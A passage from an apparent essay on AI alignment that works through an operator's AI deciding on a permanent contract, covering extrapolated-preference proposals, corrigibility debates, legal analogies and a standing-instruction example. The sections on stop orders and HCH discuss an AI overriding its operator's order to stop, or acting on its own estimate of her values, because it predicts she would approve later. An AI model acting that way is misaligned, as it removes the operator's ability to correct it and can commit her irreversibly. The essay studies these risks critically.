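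*When to Act, When to Wait* reports that moderate uncertainty, with 40% to 60% of the user profile unknown, could produce better results than a complete profile in some circumstances. The evidence for this is mixed. According to its project page, when the assistant couldn't see the profile, average satisfaction in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs rose from 0.83 with nothing unknown to 0.92 with 60% unknown, then fell to 0.80 with 80% unknown. For the other three models, satisfaction was highest with 80% unknown. One possible reason is that a simulated user with fewer definite requirements is easier to please.

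The conversations also show that questions can make users less satisfied. A user looking for a nurse became less satisfied when the assistant asked for a location, and again when it asked which city. Satisfaction rose slightly when an assistant that could see the user's profile asked about preferred nursing agencies.

A blank in a profile still only crudely represents someone like Alice, who has relevant values but hasn't yet weighed them against each other. Even if she felt clearer and more satisfied after using an assistant, that wouldn't show that it had helped her weigh them well, since a one-sided briefing could have the same effect.

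## Predicting what the operator would conclude

If Alice has no view on digital minds, her AI could estimate the view she would reach after years of good deliberation and act on that. She would never hear about the contract, so it wouldn't interrupt her day. The AI would treat her eventual conclusion as a fact it doesn't know yet, like next year's price of computing capacity, and make the best forecast it could within the hour.

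Rogero suspected that any AI that followed its developers' intentions well enough would end up doing something like predicting what the operator would conclude. Several researchers have proposed designing AIs to do this. Their proposals differ mainly in whose thinking the AI should imagine and under what conditions.

### Defining a goal by what someone would decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. The AI would extrapolate people's wishes by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. "Coherent" means that the AI should act on the wishes that converge and not on those that conflict. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but an AI could extrapolate a single operator's wishes in the same way.

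He has since contrasted this approach with building a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but still lets them stop it. An AI that follows people's extrapolated wishes would not let them stop it, since it would already be doing what they would want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that such an AI would be extremely hard to build. Its designers would have to foresee every problem they might have wanted to step in and correct, and solve it in advance.

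Christiano's early work took a similar idea and tried to make it mathematically exact. He borrowed the term "indirect normativity" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means specifying a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a reference site that alignment researchers used, expresses this as a definition of the utility U of a possible world w:

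U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)], where "do(a)" means that the AI takes that action. Alice only has to describe the kind of reflection she would trust, so she doesn't need to know U.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define what the operator would conclude in terms precise enough for a computer. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the first steps are to make a mathematical model of one human brain and to specify an environment for it. The modelled person has a powerful computer in that environment and as much time as she needs. At the end she produces a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. Christiano later said that he had wanted code that would output the utility if somebody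 ran it for a very long time. The AI would reason about the code's output without running it, as a mathematician can prove things about a number too long to write down.

Christiano claimed that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

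He and others have since found weaknesses in it. An AI might be able to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. An exact prediction of a very long deliberation may be impossible to compute, and it is hard to say what would count as a valid approximation. The modelled person could also go wrong. One critic pointed out that people can already name ways this could happen, such as social pressures inside the imagined environment, and concluded that "human values" can't mean whatever the process produces. A defender can answer that the modelled person knows about these dangers too and can take precautions, though she could still miss some. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the scheme assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and that people may favour this view because it is the easiest ethical theory to teach a computer. If Alice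 would conclude that nobody may rent out a mind whatever the benefits, it would be awkward to record that conclusion as a score for each outcome.

### A person consulting copies of herself

Christiano's next version replaced one person thinking for a very long time with many copies of a person thinking briefly. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a human who can put questions to a machine. The machine answers by perfectly imitating what the same human would say, and that imitated human also has such a machine. The name HCH is a recursive abbreviation of the title. For Alice,

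HCH(Q) = Alice's answer to the question Q when she can put further questions to HCH.

Suppose the AI asks whether it should sign the contract. The first Alice might ask whether digital minds can suffer, what she would owe them if they can, and how likely an attack is. Each question goes to another copy of Alice, who divides it again. If every copy asks ten questions and the chain stops three levels below the top, the process uses 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies. If each copy works for an hour, together they do more than six months of full-time work, and an AI that can run or predict them in parallel gets the result quickly.

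Christiano called HCH the best available precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a problematic one. Researchers disagree about whether it would match one person who thinks for a long time. In one exchange, a researcher suggested that 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a business owner could draft a contract at least as well as an owner who was already an expert. Another saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything remotely similar to long thought. The doubt matters for Alice because people don't change their minds only by dividing up questions. She might come to care about digital minds after living near some for a year, which a copy with only an hour can't do.

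HCH can also go wrong through steps that each look harmless. Christiano gave the example of asking "What does the user want?" and then asking which behaviour is best according to those values. The second question leads to an AI that pursues its own estimate of the user's values and no longer has a reason to listen to her. He thought this much worse than aiming at what the user wants, since an AI with that aim could still ask her. Even a roughly correct prediction of her values can therefore do damage, because the AI may stop treating it as a prediction.

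### Predicting a protected operator

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu about getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. An appendix returns to indirect normativity with a new definition that requires only predictions about people living in the real world while their AIs defend them. Christiano explained that the 2012 definition had involved hypothetical people very unlike those who exist.

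In outline, Alice picks a slightly later version of herself whose judgment she would trust more, perhaps after one more quiet day. That version picks another, and so on. The last version judges the possible outcomes by questioning the AI about them. The AI has to predict how people behave in fairly ordinary circumstances and what will happen in the world. It would need to be good at both to compete at all.

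This approach comes closest to the plan to separate deliberation from competition, because the AI predicts the same deliberation that the plan is meant to protect. But the contract would alter that deliberation. If the AI signs, Alice may spend ten years depending on the guarantee and conclude that the minds on her machines are content. If it refuses, she may conclude that renting out minds is wrong and be glad the AI refused. In that case she would approve of whichever choice the AI made, so predicting her approval can't settle which choice to make. A single version of Alice would have to judge both futures without having lived in either, and somebody would have to choose that version.

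### Short-term preferences on reflection

These schemes define an ultimate goal for an AI, but Christiano later used the same kind of idealisation for everyday decisions. In his exchange with Dai about whether aligned AIs can match their rivals, he said that corrigibility is about the operator's "short-term preferences-on-reflection". Several readers found this confusing, so he explained both halves of the phrase.

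Christiano used "short-term" to mean preferences about the near future. One reader took this to mean that the AI would ignore long-term concerns and give people junk food because they like the taste. Christiano said that people rank near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences, so an AI that serves Alice's short-term preferences would still take account of her health.

The phrase "on reflection" matters even for a simple wish like staying in control, because an AI that went only by how things seem to Alice now could keep her happy by giving her a false report.

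Christiano thought "actual preferences" might be a better name. The property he cared about was that Alice would rather have an AI that satisfies these preferences than any other kind. He didn't define them as whatever she would say after a particular process of reflection, because any process could fail. It might leave her selfish and opposed to everything she now cares about. But he thought such a process was the best way anyone could hope to capture her actual preferences, since any improvement could be made part of it.

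As Dai understood the idea, the AI takes an action if it could give an explanation that a hypothetical human, perhaps with help from other AIs, would judge good. The method of judging would come from hypothetical deliberation, guided by what the AI had learned about how the real human prefers to deliberate. Dai still wasn't sure whether the hypothetical human was the user, an overseer judging on the user's behalf, or a metaphor for something less like a person.

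Christiano had argued that corrigibility is relatively easy for an AI to learn, and took this as a hopeful sign. Dai replied that this isn't enough, because the AI must also learn the right way to reflect. Otherwise it might see correctly that Alice wants to be able to stop it today, but conclude wrongly that a wiser Alice wouldn't. It must also extrapolate the right person, starting from an accurate picture of her mind. If it starts with an Alice who is slightly more fearful than the real one, ten years of simulated thought may greatly magnify the error. Dai didn't think anybody had shown that these things were easy to learn. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, although nobody has a clear definition of that, and said that failing to ensure this was the main way he expected people to fail.

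### When the operator says stop

Suppose Alice finds her AI about to sign and tells it to stop, but the AI predicts that after ten years of thought she would want it to go ahead. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates with corrections despite its incentives to resist them, and they wanted someone always to be able to switch it off. Dai pointed out that an AI guided by Alice's predicted preferences might resist her actual attempt to shut it down, believing that it was serving her.

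Christiano accepted that an AI that followed people's preferences on reflection might not be corrigible, because those preferences might be for an AI that isn't. But he didn't expect Alice to end up unhappy with an AI that understood people well. He thought that if such an AI decided not to obey her, it should be right on average. He also suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

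That suggestion can make sense even if he is right about the average. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions Alice's AI misreads her values ten times, and she objects to eight of those ten. Through haste or misunderstanding, she also objects to 20 of the 990 decisions that she would have approved on reflection. If the AI predicts, each time she objects, that she would eventually approve, it is right in 20 of 28 cases, or about 71%. But suppose that halting a good action loses 1 unit of value and continuing a bad one loses 100. Obeying every objection then loses 20 units, while overriding them all loses 800.

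An AI that knew these figures would obey without enforcement. The rule is enforced in case the AI has unknowingly misread Alice and therefore attributes all 28 objections to her haste.

If the AI obeys every order to stop, Alice can make her own mistakes permanent. If she stops it in a panic and an attacker then takes everything, a better-informed Alice would have wanted it to ignore her. The rule also doesn't protect her if she never looks at the contract, and the AI was predicting her conclusion so that it wouldn't have to show it to her. An AI that acts on its predictions until she orders it to stop could sign away a fifth of her computing capacity while she was still reading.

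### Too many ideal versions of one person

The discussion so far has assumed that Alice's reflection would reach a definite conclusion and that the AI only has to find out what it is. Carlsmith's "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021) questioned this while examining the philosophical view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. The view has obvious appeal when someone is misinformed. If she wants to drink from a glass that she believes contains gin, but it contains petrol, a better-informed version of her wouldn't want to, and that seems to settle what she should do.

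But idealisation has to do much more than correct mistakes of fact. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and on this view idealisation turns that tangle into a set of values. If people already had a definite goal, one could give them more information and check that the goal stayed the same. Because they don't, there is no standard outside the process for checking whether it has produced the right values.

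Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something the present Carlsmith can't understand, and says that choosing a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or it may have become an alien that happens to have started out as him. A more ordinary example is a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehood. An altruist who learns about the novel has to decide whether her ideal self has read it, which determines what her ideal self values.

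He considered three ways of choosing the right idealisation. The first is to find a procedure that is privileged for everyone, and the obvious candidate is giving the person complete information. But knowing all the facts doesn't settle how to weigh one ultimate desire against another, and two people who learn the same facts in a different order may reach very different conclusions. The second is to use whichever procedure the person favours now, although she may be torn between several or favour a bad one. The third is to use the procedure her idealised self would favour, but this is circular, and almost any procedure can pass this test. If somebody brainwashed Alice into caring only about paperclips, the new Alice would probably approve of the brainwashing.

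For the contract, this means that her AI can't settle the matter by running more simulations. Suppose that simulated Alices who begin by reading about war and security go on to sign 80% of the time, and those who begin with animal suffering sign 30% of the time. If a share w of the simulations begin with security, the share that sign is

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w.

A majority signs if w, which sets the mixture of reading lists, is above 0.4. Running a million simulations would measure this threshold more exactly, but someone would still have to choose w, and that choice determines whether a majority signs.

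Philosophers have looked for other ways to pick among ideal selves. One discussion uses an environmentalist who, with full information and perfect consistency, could become a marine biologist, a green investor or an eco-terrorist. Choosing the ideal self closest to her present self would make her present self the standard, although the reason for idealising was that her present self is ignorant and inconsistent. Letting the ideal selves vote would usually exclude the terrorist, but the result might still seem to the real woman to have little to do with her, since the selves on the winning side could have voted the same way for incompatible reasons. The discussion ends by preferring to let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust. That respects her authority over her own life, but for Alice it means somebody has to show her the candidates. The AI was predicting her conclusion to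 avoid interrupting her, and it would now have to interrupt her with a bigger decision than the one about the contract.

The best reply, which Carlsmith also discusses, is that the ideal selves may agree about a lot. Very few versions of Alice would want to torture cats or spend her fortune on eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, her AI has a good reason to avoid it without having to determine which one is the real ideal. Most concepts are vague at the edges and still useful, and the concept of an ideal self can be too. Alice might also reasonably trust any of these versions more than her present, less informed self, even though they differ from one another.

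Some people go further and say that deferring to reflection has no downside. If the different procedures converge, Alice gains by following them, and if they don't, all the outcomes are equally good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay answered that this holds only for someone without firm convictions, since anyone else could lose something she thinks worth fighting for. Alice has no convictions about digital minds, but she does have some about her friends and her home, and a long enough reflection would examine those too.

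The appeal to agreement seems right within limits, and it gives Alice's AI a workable test. The AI can vary the reading lists, the order of topics and the length of the deliberation, and act on a conclusion only if it stays the same in every version. This would let the AI handle many decisions that Alice has never considered. But the AI couldn't use the test to decide whether to sign, because in the example the conclusion changes with the reading list.

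Carlsmith concluded that nobody is bound by what an idealised version of themselves would value. He thinks a person can treat her possible selves as advisers and listen to some more than others, but at certain points she has to create her values because there are none to discover. If he is right, predicting Alice's choice perfectly is not the same as Alice making it.

### How well anyone predicts another person's choices

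When a patient can't speak, doctors usually ask a relative to predict what the patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of such predictions, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patient and surrogate in each pair separately said what the patient would choose in hypothetical medical situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

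In a 2001 trial with 401 older patients, Peter Ditto and colleagues found that neither written instructions nor a guided conversation significantly improved surrogates' accuracy at predicting what patients would want. Related research found that relatives tend to assume the patient would want what they would want for themselves. An AI won't necessarily make that mistake, but it could instead lean towards predicting what most people want.

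Language models have produced results in a similar range. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them. It matched their answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants.

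That figure is less impressive for Alice's purposes than it sounds, because many survey questions have a popular answer. If 80% of people say yes, a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time without identifying anyone who would say no. Correlation is a stricter test because it measures how well the model predicts differences between people. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used it in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built simulated "twins" of members of an American survey panel, using each person's answers to several hundred earlier questions. They then put new questions to the people and the twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to explaining roughly 4% of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped the model predict relative differences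 between people but did little to improve its predictions of each person's exact answers. The twins' answers varied less than the people's and were more accurate for people who were educated, well off or politically moderate.

Predictions are better when the task is narrow and the model has seen many similar choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for each task. But participants in such experiments may choose between the same few options a hundred times, whereas Alice will decide about this contract once. In Zhou and Li's 2026 test of reward models, the best model picked the response a particular user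 would want less than half the time, which suggests that individual preferences were still hard to predict.

Newer models and much richer records would probably produce more accurate predictions than those in these studies. Alice's AI may have watched her for years, which would tell it far more than a two-hour interview. Even so, the evidence doesn't support letting an AI make permanent commitments just because it is sure what she would say.

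### Checking a conclusion nobody has reached

In all of these studies, the researchers could check the prediction against a choice the patient had stated or a survey the panel member had filled in. Alice has reached no conclusion about digital minds, so her AI would have to wait ten years to find out whether its forecast was right, and by then it would have signed or refused.

Even after Alice has thought for ten years, comparing her conclusion with the forecast may not show whether the AI predicted well. If she reaches a different conclusion, the AI may have predicted badly, or she may have read the books in an unlucky order. If she reaches the same conclusion, it may be because the AI acted on its forecast and changed the world she was thinking in. Showing her the forecast would invalidate the test, since knowing the predicted answer could influence her own.

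Developers could partly test such predictions against the past. They could give a model everything Alice wrote before a certain date and ask it to predict how her views changed over the next ten years. Repeating this with thousands of other people would show how well the model predicts changes of mind, which is closer to the task than predicting answers two weeks apart. The model would need to have no knowledge of the later years, or it could simply recall which opinions became fashionable. The test would also measure only what people concluded in busy and distracted lives. The AI is supposed to predict what they would have concluded after thinking well, which no record shows.

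### Where the deliberation happens

Predicting Alice's conclusion keeps the real Alice out of the competition. She doesn't hear about the threat, the deadline or who is winning. In some ways a simulated deliberation is easier to protect than a real one. An AI that thinks fast enough could simulate ten years of deliberation within the hour, so the deadline wouldn't have to rush it. It could also let the simulated Alice decide whether digital minds matter before telling her about the attack and what the contract offers. The AI can keep this news inside the simulation, whereas a real person couldn't forget that she was in danger once she had learned it.

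But the conclusion that now decides what happens to her computing capacity is the AI's prediction. Write V̂ for that prediction. As before, S is Alice's starting point and C is the course of the competition. The separation that matters for the contract is

P(V̂ | S, C) = P(V̂ | S),

and competition can break it without going near Alice. Her AI has to decide how much computing capacity to spend on simulating her, and a rival that spends nothing on such things will have more left for fighting. Under pressure it will run shorter and cruder simulations. A rival can also plant misleading evidence about her where her AI will find it. If he obtains a copy of the predictor, he can try thousands of versions of the contract on it and send the one that it approves. Trying them on the real Alice would have been much harder, because she would have noticed the second or third attempt.

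In Alice's case, a simulation detailed enough to model ten years of her thinking about ethics may itself be a digital mind, and HCH would use more than a thousand such simulations. Her AI might therefore have to run digital minds to find out whether she would object to running them. A simpler statistical forecast avoids this problem, but it is more like the digital twins than like deliberation.

So prediction preserves the separation for Alice's own thinking, but the deliberation that settles the contract now happens inside her AI, where its protection depends on how well somebody designed and tested the predictor. For decisions she can reverse, this seems reasonable, and usually better than interrupting her. If the AI lends some machines for a month because it expects her to approve, and she turns out to disagree, she has lost a little and the AI has learned something about her. But if it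 signs the permanent contract because its simulations favoured signing, it has made the decision for her, and she can't reverse it if she disagrees.

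## Standing instructions and limits on competition

Before she withdraws, Alice can choose what her AI should do when it meets a question she has never considered, which leaves less of the decision to the AI. She can do this without settling whether digital minds matter. She and her rivals could also agree to limit their competition, so that their AIs meet fewer such questions or have more time to deal with them.

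### Why no instruction covers every case

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent should do in every possible state of the world. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that perfect alignment between a principal and an agent requires, in theory, a complete contract. For a language model, somebody would have to define the right reward for every possible reply to every possible request. Even twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation combine in more than a million ways, and a list of cases can't cover facts that nobody has thought of.

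In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield looked at how human contracts work despite such gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round the vase. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes may knock it over. The worker relies on custom, law and a sense of what the employer would mind, none of which is in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AIs that could use these outside sources to fill gaps in their instructions, as people do.

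They also drew on economic work about incentives. If an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, a large bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. Developers can measure how much computing capacity an AI preserves far more easily than whether it treats digital minds decently. An AI trained mainly to preserve capacity might neglect the treatment of digital minds, even if told to care about both.

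Even when a contract can't list every case, it can specify who decides the rest. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this idea, defining the owner of an asset as whoever has the right to decide on uses the contract leaves out. Alice will want that right in the long run, but somebody has to exercise it while she is away. Agency law, trust law and military practice each divide this right differently.

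### What an agent may do without asking

American courts often consult the Restatements of Agency, in which the American Law Institute summarises the law on people who act for others. The second Restatement (1958) allows an agent to do only what he can reasonably infer the principal wants, given what the principal has told him and what he knows or should know when he acts. The third (2006) also applies this limit at the time the agent acts, and adds that an agent who knows what the principal means by a word must use that meaning. So a buyer whose employer told her to stock up on a certain paint can't rely on that instruction after learning that the paint is poisonous.

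The second Restatement has a separate rule for emergencies. It applies when something unforeseen happens, the instructions don't cover it, and the agent can't practicably reach the principal. The agent may then do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in his care.

English judges reached similar results in two railway cases. In 1874 a court made the owner of a horse repay a railway company that had paid a stable to keep it when nobody collected it from the station. In 1921 another railway company lost its case. It had sold a delayed cargo of tomatoes because they were going bad, but its staff could have contacted the owner first and hadn't tried.

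The contract with digital minds fits this rule badly. Alice's AI can reach her within the hour, so it should ask her, by the reasoning in the tomato case. But Alice has no view to give, unlike the owner of the tomatoes, who knew whether he wanted them sold. The requirement of necessity is more helpful. If using a quarter of her computing capacity for defences would protect the rest, signing a permanent contract isn't necessary, even if signing would leave her slightly better off on average.

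The principal and the courts usually review an agent's act after it is done. The principal may adopt an unauthorised act as her own or sue the agent for going too far. If she sues, the court asks whether the agent's reading of her instructions was reasonable at the time. The court is deciding who should bear a loss, so it can find the agent blameless even if the principal hates what the agent did. A finding that Alice's AI behaved reasonably wouldn't release her from the contract.

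Alice may also be bound by a signature she didn't authorise her AI to give. If a principal leads outsiders to believe that her agent has authority, they can generally hold her to what the agent agrees to, whatever she told the agent in private. But someone who knows of a limit can't claim to have been misled about it. Alice should therefore tell the AI that it has no power to make permanent commitments, and also say so publicly.

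In "Governing AI Agents" (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of keeping agents honest, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may fail with AI systems whose decisions people can't interpret and which act at great speed and scale. A human agent who exceeds his instructions may lose his savings or his licence, but an AI has neither. This seems a good reason to copy the legal test of what an agent may do, but to have somebody review irreversible acts before the AI carries them out.

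### Redirecting a gift whose purpose has failed

Trust law requires a court to review a change of purpose before the trustees act on it. Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861, leaving money to create public feeling against slavery. Before the Massachusetts courts had settled his will, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the court directed the fund towards educating freed people in the South rather than returning the money to his heirs.

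Lawyers call this power *cy-près*, from a French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible". In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 requires the court or the Charity Commission to consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether the new purpose is useful in current conditions. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, has a related rule for private trusts. If circumstances arise that the founder didn't anticipate, a court may change the terms to further the trust's purposes, following the founder's probable intention as far as practicable.

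Both rules fill the gap with a more general version of the original purpose, and somebody has to choose how general. Jackson's aim could be described as helping the victims of slavery, changing public opinion or opposing injustice, and the money would go somewhere different under each description. The purpose behind Alice's "never make money by harming people" is ambiguous in the same way.

The reviewer's own standards affect the result too. Jackson had also left money to campaign for changes to the laws on women's rights, and the court let that gift fail because it didn't accept changing those laws as a charitable purpose.

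Courts are reluctant to use the power when their only reason is that they can think of something better. Beryl Buck left a fortune to benefit Marin County, a wealthy part of California, and the fortune then grew enormously. The foundation that managed it wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused to allow this because the money could still do what she had asked. Likewise, Alice's AI should not abandon the goal she gave it merely because it finds one it expects her to like more.

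The main difference is that Jackson was dead, so the court's choice had to be final. Alice will eventually be able to speak for herself, so a reviewer acting for her should prefer an arrangement that lasts only until then. Courts also take months or years to decide such questions, but her reviewer would have to answer within the hour.

### Orders that come with reasons

Armed forces can rarely wait for a court, or even headquarters, to clarify an order. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997) divides every mission into a task and the intent behind it, and adds that "of the two, the intent is predominant." Suppose a commander orders a company to hold a bridge so that the rest of the force can cross the river. If the bridge collapses but there is a ford a mile upstream, the company should move to the ford, but an officer who knew only the task would stay at the bridge.

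The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) gives the commander's intent a similar role. When the plan breaks down, subordinates can pursue the result the commander wants without new orders, and superiors review their decisions afterwards. Subordinates must stay within the commander's intent rather than do whatever seems best to them. Their initiative also depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding, which armies build through years of common training.

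Alice should therefore write down why she is giving an instruction. She could replace "never make money by harming people" with "never make money by harming people, because I don't want my comfort to depend on someone else's misery". Her AI would then know that she objects to misery. If digital minds can be miserable, the new rule applies much more clearly to them, even though she wasn't thinking of them when she wrote it.

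This works only for questions that the reason settles. It doesn't settle how sure the AI must be that a digital mind can suffer, or whether Alice would accept some risk of misery in return for her own life. The commander at the bridge, by contrast, knew what he wanted and left open only how to get it.

Some recent work applies legal methods to written rules for AI. In "Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence" (2025), Luxi He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues treated disagreement between reasonable interpreters as a fault in the rule. They tried revising ambiguous rules until interpreters agreed more often, much as a legislature might amend a statute. They also told interpreters which methods of reading to use, as courts do. Both approaches made the interpreters' judgements more consistent. "Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI" (2026), by Kolt and others, includes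 adapting legal interpretation to AI in a wider research programme.

Alice could use the first method before she withdraws, by giving several AI systems her draft and a few hundred imagined cases and checking where the systems disagree. Agreement wouldn't prove that they had understood her, since they might share a mistake. If she invents all the cases herself, they won't cover situations she hasn't thought of.

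### A standing instruction for Alice's AI

Suppose Alice spends some time on this before she leaves and asks her friend Carol to act as reviewer. She might write:

1. Keep me safe, leave my opinions alone, and keep what I own free for uses I haven't chosen yet. The other rules serve this purpose.
2. Make no commitment that you can't end within a year.
3. If a plan might wrong someone, and I have never said whether beings of that kind matter, act as if they do. I don't want my comfort to depend on another's misery.
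4. If I would otherwise probably lose more than half of what I own, and nothing milder will prevent it, you may break rule 2. You may not break rule 3.
5. Get Carol's consent before you use rule 4. If you can't reach her, choose something that she or I can undo.
6. Don't bring these questions to me before my yearly review unless my life is in danger.

Much of this is borrowed. Rule 1 states the intent, rule 4 is a narrow version of the emergency rule, and rule 5 requires review before the irreversible step, as trust law does.

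In the contract as first described, an attacker had a 30% chance of taking all of Alice's capacity. That is below the threshold in rule 4, so rule 2 applies and the AI refuses to sign. It can spend the hour trying to buy a one-year guarantee, or start building defences, which, if they worked perfectly, would leave her only slightly worse off than signing. The AI doesn't need to interrupt her, predict her philosophy or wait for Carol.

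By setting the threshold at one half, Alice has also accepted an average loss of up to 30 to avoid binding herself for ever. If the risk of attack is exactly 50%, refusing leaves her with 50 on average, while signing would leave her with 80. She may not have noticed this loss when she picked "more than half", which is a good reason to work through some numbers before she signs the instruction.

Suppose the risk rises to 60%, nothing milder will help, and Carol agrees that this is an emergency. Rule 4 lifts the ban on permanent commitments, but rule 3 still applies. If the AI can't find out within the hour whether the minds will be well treated, it must refuse, leaving Alice with 40 on average instead of 80. She has put the interests of these minds ahead of her own security, though they may turn out to have no interests. She could reverse the order of the rules, but then a rival who wanted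 the contract signed could get it signed by making the threat large enough.

Rules 2 and 3 can also conflict. A contract to run digital minds for one year satisfies rule 2, but somebody may switch them off when it ends. If that is killing, the short contract could wrong them more than a permanent one. Alice preferred short commitments because she was thinking about her own freedom, and the rule works against its purpose when the commitment is to someone who depends on her. Rule 3 doesn't specify whether refusing to run minds that would have been glad to exist wrongs anyone.

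Rivals can exploit whatever they know about the instruction. Alice should publish rule 2, so that nobody can claim to have relied on her AI having permanent power to sign. But if she also publishes rule 4, an attacker learns how much danger he has to create or fake. Carol also becomes worth manipulating, for the same reason Alice was. Two or three reviewers who don't know each other would be harder to manipulate, but also harder to consult within the hour.

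Even so, the instruction makes the separation more secure than asking questions during the competition would. Alice wrote it before anyone had made her an offer, without a deadline, and without knowing which side of any bargain she would be on. Competition therefore didn't influence her choice of rules, although it can still affect which one applies.

### Limits that competitors could agree on

Alice's instruction binds only her own AI, but her rivals largely determine how often the AI has to rely on it. The commenter therefore expected operators to be overwhelmed without strong limits on competition. Christiano discussed several such limits.

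A full pause would help most, but he doubted that people could get one soon, since it would have to cover economic development as well as fighting. A pause that makes AI or military power less valuable also harms whoever has the most of it, so people might fight over whether to pause or which version to adopt.

Alice and Bob could instead make an early agreement that covers very little. They could agree not to look at the result of the competition. They could also agree to divide their resources long afterwards, according to a careful prediction of what they would have settled on if they had never seen the result. Christiano also imagined that Alice, if she won, could simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. If she might be part of Bob's simulation, she has a reason to treat him well. Christiano called these ideas pretty weird and admitted that he had no real story about how to cope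 with the problem. The ideas also depend on predicting what people would conclude after long deliberation, which nobody can yet do reliably. Their advantage is that Alice and Bob could reach an agreement quickly, since they can agree on a procedure without agreeing on any of its outcomes.

The parties could also keep competing, but only in ways that do little damage. For example, Christiano says states could compete to be great places to live instead of going to war. This would preserve some of the pressure that punishes bad thinking, which he was reluctant to lose altogether. In Alice's case, the parties might allow competition over the price and quality of security services and forbid threats. But the more valuable the forbidden methods are, the more effort the AIs will put into finding something that works like a threat but doesn't count as one.

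Christiano was also inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make easier, and mentioned temporary restrictions that a society would relax once people had shown a reasonably high level of competence. He noted that people often discuss permanent commitments in connection with totalitarianism, but he thought totalitarianism was a small minority of the risk. Alice and Bob could lock in bad views without a dictator if each told an AI to hold them to their current beliefs.

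Existing law restricts commitments of this kind. Courts won't enforce an agreement to sell oneself into slavery, and European consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. A law making commitments of computing capacity unenforceable after ten years would in effect limit Alice's permanent contract to ten years. A compulsory one-month waiting period would remove the one-hour deadline. Neither rule would require anyone to stop building or trading, so both should be easier to agree on than a pause. Both also address what makes her undecided wishes most dangerous.

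AIs may be able to make commitments that don't depend on courts, for instance by handing control of the machines to software that nobody can alter, so a ban would have to cover building such software. A ban would also restrict peace agreements, which are binding commitments too. If Alice can't promise Bob anything that lasts more than ten years, he has less reason to disarm, and the early agreements that Christiano hoped for become harder to make. A workable law would have to allow commitments that protect both sides' ability to deliberate, and somebody would have to distinguish those from commitments that end it.

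Dai estimated in 2021 that almost nobody was studying how to write and enforce such agreements, including how to define manipulation. He thought a great many people would already be doing so in a sane civilisation.

### The calls to pace AI development in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories wanted this option because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause.

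Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. An agreement can change this if it includes inspection. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a company racing and F the penalty if they do. Racing while the other company slows down is now worth 4 − dF, so slowing down is better when

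dF > 1.

With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations.

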